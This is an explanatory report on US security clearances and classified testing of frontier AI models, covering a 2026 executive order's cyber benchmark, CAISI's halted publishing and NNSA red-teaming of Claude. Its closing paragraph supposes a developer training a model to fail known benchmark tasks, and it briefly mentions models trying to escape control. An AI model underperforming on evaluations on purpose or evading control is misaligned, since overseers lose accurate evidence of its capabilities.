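# Security clearances and who takes part in judging the risks of frontier AI

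## What is a security clearance, and who can get one?

A security clearance is a government's formal finding that it can trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. Several million people in the United States have one, most of them in or around the armed forces. People now also need a clearance to see some of the evidence about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, tasked federal agencies with a classified process for benchmarking AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The benchmarks test hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, makes the final decision on whether a model crosses the threshold, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency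 and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. The developer may never learn the result, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Anyone outside government who wants to check that decision needs at least a clearance, and most academics, campaigners and foreign researchers cannot apply for one.

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. To evaluate such a model's capabilities, testers give it tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it, and score its attempts. The meaning of a score depends on which tasks the testers chose, how hard they worked to draw out the model's best performance, and where they set the pass mark, none of which a reader can check from the verdict alone.

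### What counts as secret

American officials classify information at three levels, according to the harm they would expect from its disclosure: Confidential (damage to national security), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). The current definitions come from President Obama's Executive Order 13526 of 2009. A clearance at one level covers the levels below it.

Some material has further rules. Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is intelligence material, often about sources and methods. Even someone with a Top Secret clearance needs specific approval to read it, and normally has to do so in a specially secured room. Restricted Data is information about nuclear weapons, along with some information about producing and using nuclear materials. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, and no official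 has to classify it.

The Energy Department grants its own clearances for nuclear secrets, called Q and L. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes the new vetting tiers in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). Q access is in the highest tier, with Top Secret and SCI, and L access is in the tier below, with Secret and Confidential. So a scientist testing a model for knowledge of warhead design may need a Q clearance, while a colleague testing the same model's hacking skills needs a different one.

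### How a person gets cleared

The basic rules are in *Executive Order 12968* (1995), published in the Federal Register, which President Clinton signed and later presidents amended. People cannot apply for a clearance on their own, and in practice an agency or a cleared contractor sponsors them. The order defines an "applicant" as someone with a conditional offer of a job that requires access to classified information. Everyone else must already be an "employee", a term that includes civil servants, consultants to an agency, contractors, subcontractors and recipients of agency grants.

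A sponsoring agency may request eligibility only for a "demonstrated, foreseeable need", and it must keep the number of eligible people to the minimum that its work requires. An agency that cleared fifty university scientists in case their opinions proved useful one day would break this rule. But the order expressly allows an agency to clear one of them for a single classified project, with a fixed end date.

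Once a candidate has a sponsor, they fill in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the answers against records and, for the higher levels, talk to people who know the candidate. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the defence department, does about 95 percent of the government's background investigations, by GAO's count. It also makes 85 percent of the decisions that follow, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

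Those decisions are called adjudications. The adjudicator works from Security Executive Agent Directive 4, a set of thirteen guidelines in force since 2017. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, past handling of protected information, outside activities and misuse of computer systems. A problem under one guideline doesn't usually decide the case, because the adjudicator has to look at the whole person, including how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened and what has changed since. But doubt counts against the candidate. For AI researchers, the guideline on foreign influence is probably the most difficult, because so many of them have family, co-authors or former employers abroad. Having a parent in Beijing doesn't automatically bar a candidate,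 but the adjudicator must consider whether a foreign government could use that parent to put pressure on them.

A favourable decision makes someone eligible for access, but they must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know. The person who holds a particular piece of information decides whether the recipient requires it for an authorised government function. Under section 2.5 of the Federal Register text, holders of information have a duty to challenge requests that look ill-founded. Expertise or a wish to inform the public isn't enough to establish a need to know. Two people with identical Top Secret clearances can therefore share an office without knowing anything about each other's work.

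The nondisclosure agreement is a contract. According to a government briefing posted by The Black Vault, an online archive of official documents, signatories who break it may face civil or administrative action. Leaking can also be a crime. The duty has no end date, even after the person leaves the job and loses the clearance. People who receive SCI also promise to show the government relevant writing before they publish it (pre-publication review). The Supreme Court enforced such a promise in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The Court let the government take his earnings from it, even though the government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information.

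An academic who accepts SCI access to learn what a secret AI test found may afterwards need a reviewer's approval to publish on the same subject, even if the work draws only on public sources.

Vetting continues after someone receives a clearance. Investigators used to re-examine people every few years. Automated checks of criminal, financial and other records have now largely replaced these periodic reinvestigations, and DCSA stopped offering them at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council is the interagency body in charge of reforming the system.

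### Citizens, and a narrow exception

Only US citizens, including naturalised citizens, can get a clearance in the ordinary way. Permanent residents can't, however long they have lived in the country.

Section 2.6 of the order makes an exception for non-citizens with "a special expertise". An agency with compelling reasons may grant one of them limited access for a specific programme, project, contract or grant. Investigators must be able to examine the person's previous ten years, and the access can't exceed the level the US government would release to the person's own country. For contractors, this permission is called a Limited Access Authorization, and it goes no higher than Secret. The sponsor must write a letter giving the compelling reason for not employing a citizen who has a clearance or could get one, according to ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearances for Non-U.S. Citizens*. That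 is hard to justify in a field with plenty of qualified Americans, but easier if the non-citizen is one of a handful of people who understand a particular technique, as some people in AI are.

Foreign officials can also see classified American information under agreements between governments, using a clearance from their own country. These agreements don't give access to a professor with no government role.

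### Companies need clearing too

A cleared engineer can do classified work for a company only if the company has its own facility clearance, under rules in part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company and show that it needs classified information for a specific contract, according to the National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*. After DCSA accepts the sponsorship, the company has 20 days to submit its documents, including an ownership chart, a security agreement with the government, a certificate of foreign interests and a list of its key managers. The most senior of those managers need personal clearances.

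DCSA then checks the company, its parent companies and its private equity backers for foreign ownership, control or influence. It looks at whether a foreign interest has the power to steer the company in a way that could expose secrets or disrupt classified contracts, even if that power has never been used. A company with foreign investors may still be cleared if DCSA accepts a remedy. This can be as light as a board resolution excluding a minority shareholder from classified matters or as heavy as a proxy agreement, under which cleared American citizens exercise the foreign owner's voting rights.

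DCSA continues to supervise contractors after they are cleared. GAO reports that in fiscal year 2025 DCSA carried out over 4,600 security reviews and documented 815 violations connected with cleared contractors, meaning failures that could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information. These violations are a fair reason for caution about adding new organisations to the system, since each one is another place where secrets can leak.

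### Refusals and the courts

A person denied a clearance has some rights of appeal within the government. The agency must give written reasons, as far as national security permits, and let the person reply and bring a lawyer at their own expense. The person can also appeal to a panel of at least three members, two of them from outside the security field. The agency head can make the final decision personally, and can also certify that part of the procedure would reveal secrets. The person cannot contest that certification.

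These appeals cover only whether a person is trustworthy. An employee cannot appeal an agency's finding that they have no need for access, because section 5.1 of the order makes that finding conclusive. Someone who never found a sponsor has no decision to appeal.

Courts offer little more, because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a naval facility that refitted Trident submarines. He lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance over past convictions and a history of drinking. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints, but the Supreme Court held that the board could not review the substance of the Navy's decision. The majority reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about how someone will behave, and that outsiders without the relevant expertise are badly placed to second-guess it. The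 justices also tied control of classified information to the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Open Casebook, a collection of law teaching materials, presents the ruling as firm constitutional support for a system that is often opaque and hard to challenge.

After *Egan*, courts can still review whether an agency followed its own procedures. Some have also heard claims that a refusal violated the Constitution, though judges disagree about how far that review can go. The Court said in *Egan* that its deference applied unless Congress had specifically provided otherwise, so under the opinion's wording, Congress could create a broader right of review by law.

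### How many people, and how long it takes

GAO puts the number of people with clearances at about 5.4 million on 1 October 2022, including about 5 million defence personnel and contractors. The count includes people in sensitive jobs who may not see classified information. ClearanceJobs, a trade news site, used an official chart for early fiscal year 2026 to read off a later figure of about 5.5 million eligible people for the defence department alone. Only 2.2 to 2.4 million of them were "in access", meaning they held a post in which they used the clearance. The chart omits the NSA and three other intelligence agencies and includes people who have left their jobs but remain eligible, as the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) acknowledges.

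So clearances aren't rare. What a university scientist lacks is a sponsor.

Reported waiting times vary widely depending on who measures them. The table gives the most recent figures for the whole process, from collecting a person's details to the final decision.

| Cases | Method | Days |
|---|---|---|
| High Risk cases (including Top Secret), January–March 2026 | Fastest 90% | 148 |
| The same, April–June 2026 | Fastest 90%, projected | 146 |
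| Contractors' first Top Secret clearance, 2026 | Average of all cases | 243 |
| Contractors' first Secret clearance, 2026 | Average of all cases | 197 |

The High Risk figures are from the Performance Accountability Council, whose target is 75 days. They are a large improvement on the 205 days that the council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* (2026) shows for a first Top Secret clearance in the last quarter of 2025. The contractor figures are DCSA's, as ClearanceJobs reported them, and are the better guide for somebody at an AI company. Of the 243 days, investigation took 97 and adjudication 126. Measuring only the fastest 90 percent of cases leaves out the complicated ones, and a researcher who has spent long periods abroad is likely to be a complicated case.

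All such numbers warrant some scepticism. GAO checked seven agencies' timeliness data for one quarter of 2024 and found that 86 percent of the figures were wrong. Much of what the government told Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 understated the wait. Agency officials say they have since corrected the method.

### Four people who want to see the same test

Suppose the NSA has run its classified benchmark on a new model, and four people would like to see the results.

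An engineer who is a US citizen works for an AI company that has a facility clearance and a government contract. Her employer sponsors her, she fills in the questionnaire, and about eight months later she has a Top Secret clearance. Her contract is for installing a model on a classified network, which has nothing to do with the benchmark. She therefore has no need to know the benchmark results, and the NSA official who holds them has no grounds for showing them to her, even if her own company built the model.

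A German professor at an American university knows more about the subject than she does, but he can't get a clearance because he isn't an American citizen. The exception could help him only if an agency wanted him for a particular project and could explain why no American would do. Even then, he would see Secret material at most, and only what the United States might release to Germany. If the results are Top Secret, he has no way to see them. An American colleague could get a clearance as a consultant or grant holder, but only if an agency asked for her.

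The analyst at a campaign group is a citizen with a clean record who left a government job last year. Her old investigation may still be recent enough for an agency to restore her eligibility without starting again. But she has no sponsor, because no agency needs her to read the results and her employer has no classified contract that would let it seek a facility clearance. Nobody has officially refused her a clearance, so *Egan* doesn't apply.

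A legislator's aide does not work for the executive branch, so his clearance depends on whether his office asks for one and on the rules of his chamber. If he gets it, he still has to persuade the officials who hold the results that he needs to see them. Congress and the executive branch have long disagreed about who should decide whether he does.

### Other reasons why information stays closed

Much of the information about frontier AI that outsiders can't read is withheld for reasons unrelated to clearances. A developer may keep its internal safety tests private because it regards them as trade secrets. A memo in which government lawyers or officials advise a minister or agency head may be privileged, so that they can give frank advice without expecting it to become public. Often an agency or company has decided not to publish something even though no rule forbids it, perhaps only because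 of embarrassment or lack of time.

| Why it is closed | Who decides | What would open it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Government officials, or the law itself for Restricted Data | Declassification; for one reader, a clearance and a need to know |
| Commercial confidentiality | The company | The company's consent, or a law or court order that compels disclosure |
| Privileged advice | The agency or client that received the advice | A waiver, or a court ruling that the privilege does not apply |
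| A decision not to publish | Whoever holds the document | A change of mind, or a records request if a federal agency holds it |

The Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records, also separates the legal categories. It has one exemption for classified information, another for trade secrets and confidential business information, and a third for privileged internal advice, but none for information that someone merely prefers not to disclose.

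A Top Secret clearance doesn't give its holder the right to read a company's safety report, and signing a nondisclosure agreement with the company doesn't give access to the NSA's files. Several of these barriers can apply to the same test. Even if the NSA declassified its benchmark, technical details the developer supplied in confidence could remain confidential, as could the legal advice on how to use the result.

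## Which decisions about frontier AI are made in classified settings?

Executive Order 14409 classifies one judgement about a frontier AI model: whether it is so good at hacking that it needs special handling. Decisions about when the developer gives the model to its first outside users, and who those users are, depend on that judgement. Officials also withhold a good deal of unclassified information, and a clearance is little help in getting it.

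Alarm over one model, Anthropic's Mythos, led to the order. In April 2026 a preview of Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An early draft of the order would have made pre-release vetting mandatory, and a later one gave the government access to each model for 90 days. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* reports that President Trump postponed a signing planned for 21 May, saying he didn't want to impede the American lead over China. The version he signed on 2 June is voluntary and reduces the access period to 30 days.

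### Who builds the test and sets the pass mark

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave three bodies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. They are the Treasury, the NSA (acting for the defence department) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. They had to consult several others, including the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The order doesn't mention NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which until then had been the government's main tester of unreleased models.

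The order doesn't specify the benchmark's tasks or the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might consider this gap. The order also doesn't state a classification level, so an outsider can't tell from the text whether seeing a result requires a Secret or Top Secret clearance.

The wording on the NSA director's role is unclear. The agencies must "determine the threshold at which an AI model should be designated", and the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the director. Read strictly, this means the director sets the threshold, and a later clause leaves "the Federal Government" to decide whether a particular model meets it. Most commentators, including Tech Policy Press, have read the sentence more broadly. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) says the director controls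 the designation itself. The difference probably matters little in practice, since the NSA helps to build the test on either reading. The director has to consult ONCD, the science adviser, CISA and other defence officials, but doesn't need their agreement.

The only provision for outside experts in Section 3 allows the agencies to share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order does not define a researcher or give criteria for when sharing is appropriate. To see a classified assessment, a researcher still needs a clearance and a need to know.

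The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help somebody make a dangerous virus, or that tried to escape its developer's control, wouldn't become a covered frontier model for that reason. Developers and CAISI test for some of those dangers under other arrangements.

### Thirty days, and then the partners

Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a group of banks and software firms on 31 March. It can ask the government to run the benchmark while the model is under development. If the model is above the threshold, the developer may offer the government access for up to 30 days, in this case from 1 March. The banks and software firms get the model on 31 March, and the public gets it later, on a date the developer chooses.

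The order counts the 30 days back from release to "other trusted partners", although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. These partners are organisations that use the model early to strengthen their own systems before attackers have the same tool. The order doesn't specify how long the partners should have the model to themselves. It also doesn't limit how long the benchmark test may take before the 30 days begin, so a developer who takes part could wait longer than a month.

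The developer must protect its interests in this arrangement through the conditions on access, which are to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, the risk of misuse by insiders, intellectual property, permitted use and nondisclosure. The Congressional Research Service noted that, in return for closer cooperation on security, a company may face more searching questions about how it designed and trained the model.

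Developers "collaborate with the Federal Government" to choose the trusted partners. The order's only criteria for this choice are promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. Another section directs CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A university laboratory could qualify as a trusted partner, but nothing in the order suggests that one would be chosen. The order also does not require partners to have a facility clearance, so an organisation could be using a covered frontier model without being allowed to see the test result that led to its designation as one.

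Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware cites Anthropic, which sued after the defence department labelled it a supply chain risk and so barred defence contractors from using its technology. Londoño's concern is hard to test because, without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials turned down a partner for security or political reasons.

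Under section 3(c), the section cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Under the order, a developer can release even the world's most capable hacking model without first showing it to the government. According to the Congressional Research Service, dangerous models could be missed if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem.

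The administration does not rely only on voluntary cooperation. The Congressional Research Service points to a separate case in which the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer deciding whether to volunteer its next model will know about that case.

### GOLD EAGLE

Section 2(d) of the order gives many of the same agencies a different job. The Treasury, working with the NSA, CISA and ONCD, had 30 days to form a clearinghouse, a central office that coordinates the search for software flaws, checks them and helps get the most urgent ones fixed first. The White House launched it as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July, 12 days late. Participation is voluntary, and the clearinghouse is separate from the review of frontier models, according to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

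GOLD EAGLE mostly coordinates and doesn't order companies to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that, at launch, the administration hadn't specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The practical work looks fairly routine. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) describes software that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates before CISA opens a case in its existing disclosure system. CISA wanted the help because AI tools were producing so many reports. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had promised too much but expected some benefit for organisations deciding what to patch first.

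A company that works with GOLD EAGLE can learn about a flaw in its software without learning how any model scored on the NSA's test. The order doesn't require a security clearance to take part.

### A finished framework that few have read

The voluntary framework sets out how developers are to work with the government on this. The White House said the agencies had finished it by the 1 August deadline, but it wouldn't disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials planned to brief companies on 4 August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

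Even the best-informed companies had incomplete information about the framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian article based on reporting by Axios. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, citing people familiar with the plans, reported that these three companies and Meta hadn't seen the details of the final version before the briefing. It also reported that the framework was expected to resemble evaluations already under way. A smaller developer without an invitation would have to decide whether to volunteer without knowing the terms.

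According to tportal, an official told Axios that the government wouldn't necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified. The remark suggests that at least part of the framework is unclassified. If so, the review involves two kinds of secrecy, since the president ordered a classified benchmark and officials chose not to publish some or all of the rules for taking part. tportal reported that the criteria for covered models and the testing method go only to developers and researchers who need them for their work. ONCD has since declined to produce key documents requested in a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

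The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither companies nor the government had to release the results of a review, or even say that one had taken place. A week earlier, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had voluntarily disclosed that the company had submitted its Astra model and said that the process was "productive". The public therefore knew that officials had reviewed Astra but not what they had found.

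### How CAISI stopped publishing

CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, changed its name and purpose. As a civilian body, it could share its findings with the public and other researchers. It lost much of that freedom in the spring of 2026, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Hindustan Times article by a Wall Street Journal reporter that relies largely on unnamed sources.

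In April a former Anthropic researcher became head of CAISI. Within days the White House asked him to resign, and some officials thought the reason was the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, the new agreements allowed testing in classified environments, so cleared staff could work with material they couldn't use on an ordinary computer. Developers also gave CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards, which let testers measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

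CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some on unreleased models. That is the number of tests, not of published reports. The Congressional Research Service noted that CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. Outsiders had therefore depended on CAISI's willingness to publish.

The announcement of the new agreements soon disappeared. By 11 May its web address led to an error message, and later to CAISI's home page. Officials didn't immediately answer Reuters' questions about it, according to *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Journal's sources later said White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they completed the executive order.

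On 5 June, three days after signing the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on the government's own use of AI. He directed military and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. He also directed the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director to help companies secure their data centres and advanced AI technology. In *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) described the aim as guarding both from foreign adversaries. These decisions about using and protecting models are separate from the decision on whether a model crosses the NSA's threshold. According to the Journal article, the memorandum's section on AI threats names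 security officials but not CAISI.

By the following week, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials saw the instruction as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to take control of model evaluation, and complained that the order assigned a new group work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI's powers. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together.

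Classification can't fully explain this halt, because the instruction applied to CAISI's model assessments generally, including the kind it had previously been free to publish. An assessment based on secret material would have been withheld from the public anyway.

The halt also continued after the framework was completed. On 8 November CAISI was still not publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. Its head had left in April, the successor had resigned after a few months, and the director of NIST was filling in. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence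 and money. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14434 of 29 September tells agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". CAISI has changed its name again and is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

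Some related work has appeared in public since June:

- In July NIST opened a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.
- In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark of 600 questions that it had developed in partnership with CAISI. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they often answered questions even after recognising that the answers might be misused, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported. Scale held back the test data so that models couldn't learn the answers in advance.
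- On 24 November CAISI asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives its user. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives 22 February as the closing date.

The guide describes how to test a model but doesn't report findings about any particular one. As of early December, there was no public sign that CAISI had resumed publishing its assessments.

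### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new task force on AI policy, the Super Intelligence Force. The task force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due in 120 days, or on 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

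The Force covers more than the benchmark. The conservative news site RedState reports in *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) that the Force, at its first meeting in mid-October, asked the president's council of science advisers to study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. According to media reports collected in the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force's charter also proposes examining whether AI laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their safeguards.

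Public interest groups therefore have a formal way to give their opinions to a body led by an intelligence chief, but they can be consulted without seeing the evidence. For example, their experts could argue that the hacking threshold is too high without knowing what it is. Press reports name David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as the external participants.

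The Force is also following up the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Members of the task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed that each would hire an external auditor by the end of the year and aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). What the auditors may disclose will depend largely on their contracts with the companies.

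### What depends on the classified result

| Decision | Who makes it | Does it depend on the classified test? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model is a covered frontier model | The NSA director, on the usual reading | Yes |
| Whether trusted partners wait up to 30 days while the government has the model | The developer, by volunteering | Yes, the window is for covered models |
| Which partners get early access | The developer and the government together | Yes, for covered models |
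| Whether to release a model to the public | The developer | No, though the review may affect the date |
| Which reported software flaws to deal with first | GOLD EAGLE's agencies and the organisations that use or make the software | No |
| Whether CAISI publishes an assessment | CAISI, under White House instructions | No |
| Whether a company is keeping to the accord | Its own board committee, with an external auditor | No |

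The test may have more influence than the table implies. A developer that learns its model is above the threshold may add safeguards or postpone the public launch, though the order requires neither. If it postpones the launch, customers and investors would see only the later date.

The classified route also works only if the developer volunteers. Otherwise, the order gives the NSA no right to test the model before release. The agency could still test the version sold to the public, but by then attackers could be using it too.

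## Why are some AI tests classified?

Some dangerous abilities can't be measured properly without secret information. To find out whether a model could help somebody build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know the right answers, and American law treats many of those answers as secret. A developer that avoids classified material has to ask easier or less direct questions. If the government gave up classified testing, the public tests that replaced it would be weaker.

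This argument is much stronger for nuclear weapons than for biology, with hacking somewhere in between.

### Nuclear weapons

New nuclear information that fits the definition of Restricted Data counts as classified until the head of the Energy Department's Office of Classification decides otherwise, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*. If a private party produced it without a government contract, only the energy secretary or deputy secretary can make that decision, and it must be in writing.

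Suppose a developer wants to ask its model how to shape a component of a warhead. An engineer without a clearance can type the question, but to grade the reply she needs the correct answer, which is Restricted Data. She could collect answers from websites and old books, but she wouldn't know which ones were right, and a cleared physicist couldn't tell her. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm the technical accuracy of such material, even when it is already public, because their comments could do more damage than the original publication.

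A set of questions can also be classified even when each fact in it is public. Officials may classify a collection of unclassified facts if their selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value. A good exam on bomb-making would probably qualify, because a reader could learn from it which problems matter and in what order to solve them.

OpenAI ran into these limits when it tested GPT-4.5 in early 2025. According to the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, OpenAI's published account of the tests, the company used no classified information or Restricted Data, which limited its ability to assess some steps in weapons development. Instead it used two sets of multiple-choice questions by Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, and the other had 87 that required expert or practical knowledge of subjects such as enrichment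 and evading radiation detectors. OpenAI's highest-scoring system, a research tool called deep research, got 77 percent on the first set and 74 percent on the second.

These scores show that the system knew a lot about nuclear engineering, but they can't show whether it could have supplied the secret details a bomb-maker would still need. OpenAI judged that GPT-4.5 couldn't meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear weapon, but added that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the Energy Department.

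### What the government could tell Anthropic

In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment. Its staff red-teamed the model, meaning they tried to get it to reveal dangerous information. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in such an environment before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

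The NNSA's experts could ask any question and recognise a correct answer, but Anthropic needed findings it could use on its ordinary systems. After a year of red-teaming, the agency gave the company a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing weapons rather than about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic said the agency wrote the list at a classification level that let the agency share it with the company's team.

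Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories. The NNSA couldn't share classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic generated hundreds of these from examples the NNSA supplied and ran them through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether it had labelled them correctly. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the company announced the classifier in August 2025.

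In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 96.2 percent. The test was small, as Anthropic developed just over 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. If the percentages come from those prompts, about 220 were harmful and 80 harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

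Eighty harmless prompts are too few to rule out false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless conversations would still have about a one in eleven chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. Small error rates matter because real attempts to build a bomb are rare. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects are harmful, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It would catch about 95 harmful conversations and flag 999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

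The classifier raised false alarms once Anthropic started using it on a share of Claude's real traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic said the system was working well but gave no error rate for real traffic.

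Cleared testers can produce something useful to people without clearances. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But the classifier only detects what a user is asking about, so an outsider can't use it to learn how much Claude knows about building a bomb, which is what the NNSA set out to test.

### Hacking

Much hacking knowledge is public, and so are many tests of it. OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 on more than 100 publicly available puzzles in which the player must break into a program to retrieve hidden text. With 12 attempts at each, the model solved 53 percent of the high-school puzzles and 2 percent of the professional ones. Models have since become much stronger, but anyone can still run this kind of test without a clearance.

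A classified test can include software flaws that the public doesn't know about. Suppose the NSA knows of an unpatched flaw in a common internet router and gives a model the router's code to see whether it finds the flaw. The model can't have memorised the solution from the web, so this is a better test than an old puzzle. If the task were published, criminals would learn where to look, and foreign intelligence services would learn that the NSA knows about the flaw. Those services would also learn what the agency hasn't found if they saw a large enough set of tasks.

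Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, criticizes Executive Order 14409 but accepts part of this argument. She wrote in Tech Policy Press that classifying the benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. The strength of this argument depends on the benchmark's tasks, which the government hasn't described. If they all use old flaws that software companies have already fixed, there is much less to protect.

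The other reason for hiding the tasks is that developers could train their models on them. This could happen by accident, if the tasks were on the web when a developer collected its training data. It could also be deliberate, since a developer might want a low score to avoid the 30-day government review. Such a developer could train its model to fail the known tasks while keeping the rest of its hacking skills.

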